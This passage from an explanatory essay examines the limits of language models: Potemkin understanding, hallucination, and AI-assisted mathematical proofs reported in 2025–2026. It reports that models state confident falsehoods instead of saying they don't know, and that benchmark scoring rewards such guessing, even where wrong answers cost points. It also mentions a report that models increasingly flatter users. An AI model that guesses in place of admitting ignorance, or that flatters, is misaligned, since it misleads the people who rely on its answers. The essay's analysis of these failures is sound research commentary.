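Another 2025 paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examines what justifies using exams to test AI. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Keyon Vafa of the planetary orbits study, point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can usually also recognise one. We learn much less from the exam if a model can give the definition without being able to use it.

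In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. They failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example.

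This result is closer than the others to what people mean by "it doesn't really understand", because the models had the relevant knowledge but sometimes failed to apply it. The failure is a matter of degree, though, since they applied it correctly more often than not. The models tested are also out of date.

A 2026 test suggests that the gap between what models know and how well they use it remains but is closing. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) has 400 messages written as if from people who can't use the help that most advice takes for granted, such as a student who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5. All 15 models did better at working out the person's situation than at giving advice the person could follow. Their scores for advice were 24% lower on average, but only 5% lower for GPT-6.1-Sol, the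 strongest model in the test.

The safety of the advice improved less. No model averaged more than about 3.1 out of 5, and GPT-6.1-Sol was no better than several weaker models at avoiding advice that could get the person punished by their family, employer or community. A model can evidently become much better at interpreting a situation without improving as much at predicting what will happen to someone who acts on its advice.

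### Uneven ability on longer tasks

AI ability is just as uneven on longer tasks. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on each task, the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others that take people about as long.

Nobody could have predicted which tasks the model would complete just by knowing whether it had understanding. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who can do one job can often learn a similar one in a few weeks, and employers rely on that when they hire. They can't safely assume the same of an AI agent without testing it on both jobs.

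### Missing understanding or missing examples?

The sceptics were right about the kind of failure to expect. Models took shortcuts, made mistakes when given irrelevant details and failed to use facts in an unfamiliar direction, often while scoring high on standard tests. Anyone who relied on those scores alone would have trusted the models too much.

Critics were much less successful when they treated the failures as permanent. Most of the researchers who found the failures were careful not to do this. Lake and Baroni wrote about what "current models" were missing and suggested remedies, and McCoy and colleagues tried one themselves. But others cited the results as proof that neural networks would never generalise.

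Coverage is the more useful explanation for predicting where a model will fail. It predicts that a model will find Tom Cruise's mother more easily than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and that a model trained on tidy word problems will subtract the small kiwis. "It doesn't understand" predicts only that the model will fail somewhere, and it can lead people to misdiagnose the failure. Keller and Eisenmann recount that critics took errors on altered false-belief stories as a sign that models can't represent what other people think. Researchers later found that many of the errors came from failing to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag. When they stated this explicitly, the models got many of the stories right.

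But coverage doesn't explain why a network needed 32 examples of "jump" when a person needs none, or why correcting one error often fails to fix similar ones. Extra training helped BERT with some new types of sentence and not others, and the Go program that had learned to defend against one kind of loop lost to another. Someone who had grasped the rule would not need a separate lesson for each case. Here the sceptics did predict that models would need more examples than people and get less out of each one, which does not follow from a simple count of training examples.

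That difference can be measured, and it varies between systems. GPT-3 needed 14 worked examples for a test that earlier networks had failed after thousands, although it had first been trained on a large part of the web.

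## Hallucination

A **hallucination** is a false statement that a model produces fluently and with apparent confidence. In May 2025, researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, was born in the autumn.

Many critics argue that a language model has no grasp of truth and can only produce text that sounds plausible, so it is bound to hallucinate. They conclude that developers can't remove the fault and that nobody can rely on the system. A 2024 article in Scientific American had the headline "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating".

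This argument rests on three claims: that models hallucinate because they have no grasp of truth, that they always will, and that this limits what people can use them for. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Even if the first is true, further training might still stop models from hallucinating. Hallucination might also be permanent but so rare that it hardly matters.

### Birthdays and spelling

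*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pre-training would lead a model to make false statements even if its training text contained none.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a certain threshold, we count the model as answering "true", and otherwise as answering "false". The researchers showed that

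error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − two corrections.

If the corrections are small, a model that gets 10% of the test wrong will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

A model can fail the test in two ways. It may give a falsehood a high probability, in which case it will sometimes write that falsehood. Or it may give a true statement too low a probability, and the missing probability then goes to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false.

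One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other is small when the model is **calibrated**, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Pre-training tends to produce calibration because if a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce its average penalty.

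How well a model does on the test depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelled word it has never seen. It can't work out somebody's birthday without having read it, because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but no program could sort them by the pets' birthdays.

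To estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong, Kalai and his co-authors used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many other birthdays probably don't appear, and a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

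In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm this relationship. They add that it doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places on the web. They suggest the reason is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

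Some errors come from the way a model receives text, not from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it harder to count the letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its written reasoning and correctly counted one.

The critics are right that nothing in pre-training labels statements as true or false. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 theory, on which the later work builds, has no real notion of truth either. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by the theory's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

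But saying that a model has no grasp of truth can't explain why it gets capitals right and obscure birthdays wrong. As with brittleness, the coverage of the training text is a better guide to which answers to check.

### A 20% chance of being right

After pre-training, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Its expected score for guessing is

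0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

compared with 0 for "I don't know". However unlikely a guess is to be right, it never does worse than an honest admission. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score for the same guess becomes

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6,

and the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

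L / (1 + L).

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. Of ten influential benchmarks that the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave a little.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Anyone comparing only the percentages of correct answers would have preferred o4-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors.

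The researchers then told both models that wrong answers would carry no penalty. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

This shows that benchmark scoring rewards guessing, but not how much it contributes to hallucination in current models. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that partly blames other people's benchmarks. Still, the arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

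### Whether models can tell when they are guessing

Better scoring would achieve little unless a model had some information about which of its answers were likely to be right, and the SimpleQA results suggest that it does. When GPT-5-mini could decline, about 43% of the answers it gave were correct. When told to guess, it answered roughly another 62% of the questions, but its score rose by only about 6 percentage points, so it was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had previously declined.

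Calibration studies found such signals earlier. Before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often its answers were right, though they matched less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and others at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate.

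A simple way to use this information is to ask the same question twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree. In the 2026 experiments, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. Both models would therefore score lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

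Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to refuse a question or invent an answer. The researchers found internal activity representing "can't answer" that was on by default. When a question mentioned a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, activity representing a familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" activity, and the model answered. When they asked which sport was played by "Michael Batkin", a name they had made up, the "can't answer" activity stayed on, and the model said it didn't know of him. When they then artificially turned on the activity for familiar names, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

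The same mechanism seems to cause some ordinary hallucinations. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper by other people. It apparently recognised Karpathy's name well enough to suppress the refusal, but not well enough to recall his papers. This is a specific fault in how the model judges its own knowledge, and it would be hard to describe without supposing that the model makes such judgements.

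But models don't use the information nearly as well as they could. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers also told four leading models that a wrong answer would lose them the equivalent of three or nine points. All four still guessed so often that their scores were negative, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### What the impossibility proofs show

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) try to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that hallucination is permanent. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the correct answers. They prove that no model can learn every function a computer could calculate, and conclude that models used as general problem solvers will inevitably hallucinate.

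The proof uses **diagonalisation**. Roughly, we number all the models in some large class 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number a list of questions in the same way. We then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer from the model with the same number. Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on, so no model in the class gets everything right.

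The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support the critics' argument. The result applies to every computer program in the class, including one that understood everything it was told, so the errors it guarantees don't come from a failure to grasp truth. It also counts "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever the function gives an answer, though most users would much prefer that reply to a false one.

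The proof that hallucination is inevitable also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. It would hold even if a model made only one mistake in a trillion answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the result and argues that, with enough good training data, the probability of such an error can become very small.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the proof to show that models will always need outside help, such as a search system or a human checker. The advice is sensible, but the theorem also applies to a model combined with a fixed database, because the combination is still a computer program. The database helps because it contains facts that the model lacks.

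The result about birthdays applies only to calibrated models fresh from pre-training, and post-training can change how they respond when they are unsure. Kalai and his co-authors describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would make a poor general assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer.

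Avoiding false statements can make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite other proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce many valid ones. Developers therefore have to choose how many questions a model should decline to avoid one error. A model that can answer more questions correctly can decline fewer of them at the same error rate.

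### Answers from memory and answers with search

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures knowledge and guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web. The **net score** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The **hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

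The first results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), supported a harsh view of the models of the time. All but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leaders have improved a great deal since then, as a later Artificial Analysis ranking and the newest one, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show:

| Date | Best net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
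|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Slightly above 0 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 26–28% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| Spring 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| Late 2026 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The latest figures come from a revised set of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But the revision can't explain the improvement, because the company removed questions that models found too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

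TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that the model's hallucination rate of 91% meant that when it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance. It did not mean that 91% of all its answers were false. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, which helps to explain how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, can have the third-lowest rate in the latest ranking, at 8%.

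Claude Fable 5.2 is the opposite case. It gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. The rate is high because the model still answers most of the questions it can't answer correctly. But only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got about 24% of the earlier set of questions wrong, according to figures Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September.

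These questions are hard and models must answer them from memory, whereas people often let a model search the web. OpenAI reported in 2025 that some models came close to 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably used search, since the best of the four leading models in the 2026 experiments got 71% right without it. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist.

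Search doesn't fix every error. A model may still guess when it finds nothing, and looking things up doesn't help it count the letters in a word. Search also depends on the right query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that misreads the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

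Whether people can rely on a model depends on the questions they ask, the tools it has and how serious a mistake would be. An error rate of one in eight may be tolerable for a student who checks the answers against a textbook, but it would be unacceptable for someone who wants to know how many people a lift can safely carry and cannot check the answer.

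## Mathematics and the claim that machines cannot discover anything new

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Critics of AI have since turned her remark into a general claim that machines can't discover anything new.

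Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that machines cannot discover anything new. A new proof is a discovery, and people or programs can check it step by step, so a model can't succeed just by sounding plausible.

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, but that this didn't settle what other machines could do. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out in advance what they would do. He suspected that people who thought machines couldn't surprise us were assuming that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of arithmetic fit on a page, but learning them doesn't tell you every theorem that follows from them. Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from what they had been taught.

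### What "interpolation" means

The modern version of Lovelace's remark is that a language model can only **interpolate**, which means filling in the gaps between the examples in its training data.

Interpolation has an exact meaning in geometry. An example described by *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the examples. In one dimension, this means it lies between the smallest example and the largest. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun pointed out that the number of examples needed to surround a typical new point grows exponentially with *d*. For points spread evenly through a ball in 1,000 dimensions, that number is about 10^147. No training set is anywhere near that large, so in this sense models almost always extrapolate, even on easy questions.

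People usually make the looser claim that a model can only recombine ideas already in its training text. This is harder to test, because most human discoveries also combine older ideas. The claim becomes a forecast only when somebody names a result that recombination couldn't produce.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match human mathematical ability, and Penrose has defended a more detailed version since 1989. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

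A **formal system** is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. The argument then goes as follows:

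1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything a mathematician can prove.
2. If F proved G, then G would be false. F could also verify that it had proved G, and so would prove the opposite of G as well. F would then be inconsistent.
3. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore do something F cannot, so F doesn't capture her ability after all. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system, so mathematical understanding is not computation.

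The argument fails at step 4. The mathematician has shown that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent.

For a short, familiar list of axioms, she may have good grounds for believing this. But F is supposed to describe everything she could ever prove, and it might be a huge, complicated set of rules that nobody has examined. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. The axioms of naive set theory, for example, turned out to contradict each other, as the mathematician Terence Tao recalls in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

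A machine can also add the assumption that F is consistent, and the enlarged system then proves G. That system has its own unprovable statement, which the mathematician can point out if she trusts the system. The machine can then add another assumption. Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that people might be cleverer than any given machine, but that other machines might then be cleverer again. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve.

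Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't stop a machine from proving ordinary theorems. A program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof. If a theorem has a proof from the standard axioms, the program will eventually find it. This is hopeless in practice, since with 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 strings of length 1,000. As in chess and Go, the practical question was therefore whether a machine could find a good result without searching through everything.

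Penrose has continued to defend his view of the mind. In a 2025 interview he said that "artificial intelligence" was the wrong name, because intelligence involves consciousness and these devices aren't conscious. We can't infer from that definition which theorems computers will prove.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Those problems already had solutions. In 2026, models began to settle famous questions that had none:

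| Date | Result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the Olympiad | Olympiad graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's |
| 20 May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof |
| 20 July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A short calculation, repeated in proof-checking programs |
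| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Several independent proof-checking programs |
| 23 November 2026 | Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Both came with versions for a proof-checking program |

A list of successes doesn't show how often models fail. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much help people gave.

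He considers the First Proof project better evidence. Its organisers collect research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never put online, which rules out copying an answer from the web. In the second batch, experts refereed solutions from four AI systems that used models public by 28 May 2026. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

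### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives nearly 2*n* pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a way to get more pairs from a grid.

Suppose that one unit is five grid steps. Each point then has partners five steps away along its row and column. Because 3² + 4² = 5², it also has partners three steps across and four up, four across and three up, and so on. That makes 12 partners for each point away from the edge, or nearly 6*n* pairs altogether. Other distances fit the grid in even more ways. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as

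n^(1 + c / log log n),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement, so that none can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

An internal OpenAI model found an arrangement of points that disproves the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and explains what was new in it.

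Each point on Erdős's grid corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a system called a **number field**. Every number field has a degree, which is 2 for this one, and there are many richer fields. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one richer field and use larger and larger numbers from it, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this gives the same bound whichever field you choose. Nothing in the calculation suggests trying a whole sequence of fields.

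The model did the opposite. It kept the relevant sizes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. Roughly, its arrangements have A^d points, each with B^d partners, where *d* grows with the degree while A and B stay fixed and greater than 1. The number of pairs is then about A^d × B^d / 2, so the exponent approaches

1 + log B / log A.

This exponent doesn't fall towards 1 as the number of points grows. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would approach 1.1. In the simplified proof the gain is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture.

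The construction needs fields that stay well behaved as their degree grows. Mathematicians had known since the 1960s that such fields exist and had already used them to design codes. The proof therefore uses known tools, but nobody had combined them to solve this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The model's written reasoning includes the idea that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

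Arul Shankar reports that the model spent a significant majority of its reasoning trying to construct a counterexample to the conjecture. Most experts believed the conjecture was true, so if the model had simply followed the opinions in its training text, it would have tried to prove it.

A later experiment suggests that the discovery wasn't a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had independently reached the central design of OpenAI's construction. Unlike OpenAI, however, the researchers already knew that the problem was worth the effort.

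Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise could also have found the counterexample if they had looked, but that they had no particular reason to. Thomas Bloom credits the model's patience and wide technical knowledge, which let it persist with an approach that a person might have dismissed. The result is new under either explanation, and both suggest that models are likely to succeed next on problems where the necessary tools exist but few people know all of them or have time to try them.

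### A counterexample found before its explanation

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map also never sends two distant points to the same place, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

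Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), as substitution confirms. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with a proof-checking program. They note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

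In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the map. About 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation after seeing the formula. In Tao's account, the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. These inputs can't be close together, because a condition on the inputs keeps the linear polynomial's root apart from the roots of the quadratic. A further step turns the set of possible inputs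 into ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why that step works.

### From counterexamples to proofs

Timothy Gowers, who contributed to the paper on unit distances, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer getting lucky after trying many constructions, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea.

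To make this difference measurable, Gowers suggested judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree. He guessed that the complete series would be fairly short, and that AI might have an advantage only on problems of this kind. But he didn't expect this limit to last, and bet that models would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

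He was right within six months. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, said the proof invented "a completely new bizarre code", and it is hard to describe inventing a code as filling in a gap between known examples.

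The **Riemann hypothesis**, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about primes in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable at the time, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof by November.

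Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof is logically valid. Every step can be valid even if the code proves the wrong statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Sutherland's *Verification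 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. By the argument above, a program that listed strings of symbols would eventually have reached this proof too.

These checks also address the worry about hallucination from the previous section, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a false step, however often a model writes one.

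Claude had human help with the Riemann proof. Alpöge says he guided Claude towards combining two quite different ideas, and that Claude then went far beyond him as they neared a proof. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints. Aaronson called his post about the proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So many readers took the title as an insult to the models that he added a note saying he was being ironic.

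Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of **VP ≠ VNP**, which compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables both have a huge number of terms, but there is a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that by Anthropic's bound, an *n* × *n* table needs at least about

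exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, because n^k = exp(k × log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than any multiple of log n.

Zhang Jiaxin (2026) writes in *Two AI companies announce proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the same day*, a Chinese news report, that Anthropic said an internal version of Claude found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Zhang also quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, and Varun Kanade of Oxford, who said the related P versus NP problem would still need new methods.

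On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the number of steps the fastest methods need to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) grows roughly as n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports having often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. As with the unit distance conjecture, a model that could only repeat the experts' opinions would have got this wrong.

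### Choosing the questions

Some mathematicians changed their minds during 2026. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that a colleague who had always answered enthusiasm about AI with calm counterexamples said after the October release, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire."

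Others now claim that AI can't ask original questions, rather than that it can't find original answers. *Terence Tao Explains The Math Behind AI* (2026), a blog post from June, reproduces a video description saying that Tao thinks AI still can't ask "a genuinely new question". The wording is the publisher's, but the difference it points to is real, since people such as Riemann and Erdős posed the famous problems that models solved in 2026. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observed in May that AI had done its best independent work by going through lists of existing problems and solving some of them, whereas a person chooses a few questions out of curiosity.

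Tsimerman has imagined what research would be like with an oracle that could settle any statement but couldn't make definitions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him saying that you would "immediately ask your oracle a thousand questions". He doesn't seem to expect this division of labour to last long. In July, when he won a Fields Medal, he predicted that within two years AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics. Gowers also guesses that models will soon be very good at asking interesting questions and building theories.

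A model can pick two 50-digit numbers at random and ask for their sum, which is probably a question nobody has asked before. Critics must therefore mean that models can't pick questions worth answering. People judge whether a question is worth answering partly by what it leads to, which may take decades to find out. This makes the critics' claim harder to test than a claim about proofs, but experts could still rate questions without being told whether a person or a model had posed them.

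### Building a theory

Solving a problem also differs from creating the concepts that make it solvable. To test whether a machine can create such concepts, Peter Sarnak has proposed an "AlphaZero Test", named after the program that learned chess from its rules alone. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture limits the size of certain whole numbers that come from multiplying out an infinite product. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades developing. To pass, a program would have to find a substitute for that geometry.

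Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test in physics. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Deriving a theory is harder than fitting data. The network trained on planetary orbits, for example, predicted them well without finding Newton's law.

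Success would be impressive, because the answer couldn't be in the training text. But it might not satisfy someone who thinks machines only recombine ideas. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Bernhard Riemann had created the geometry that general relativity needed in the 1850s, and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law. If putting these together counts as mere recombination, then so does Einstein's own discovery of the theory. Failure would also be hard to interpret, since a system might fail only because much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

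### Knowing why a proof works

Tao worries mainly that proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can understand them. He warned in August that mathematicians might soon have "a verified proof of a major result" that nobody could explain. Three months later, the Riemann proof fitted that description. Rubinstein (2026) has been writing a guide to it, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

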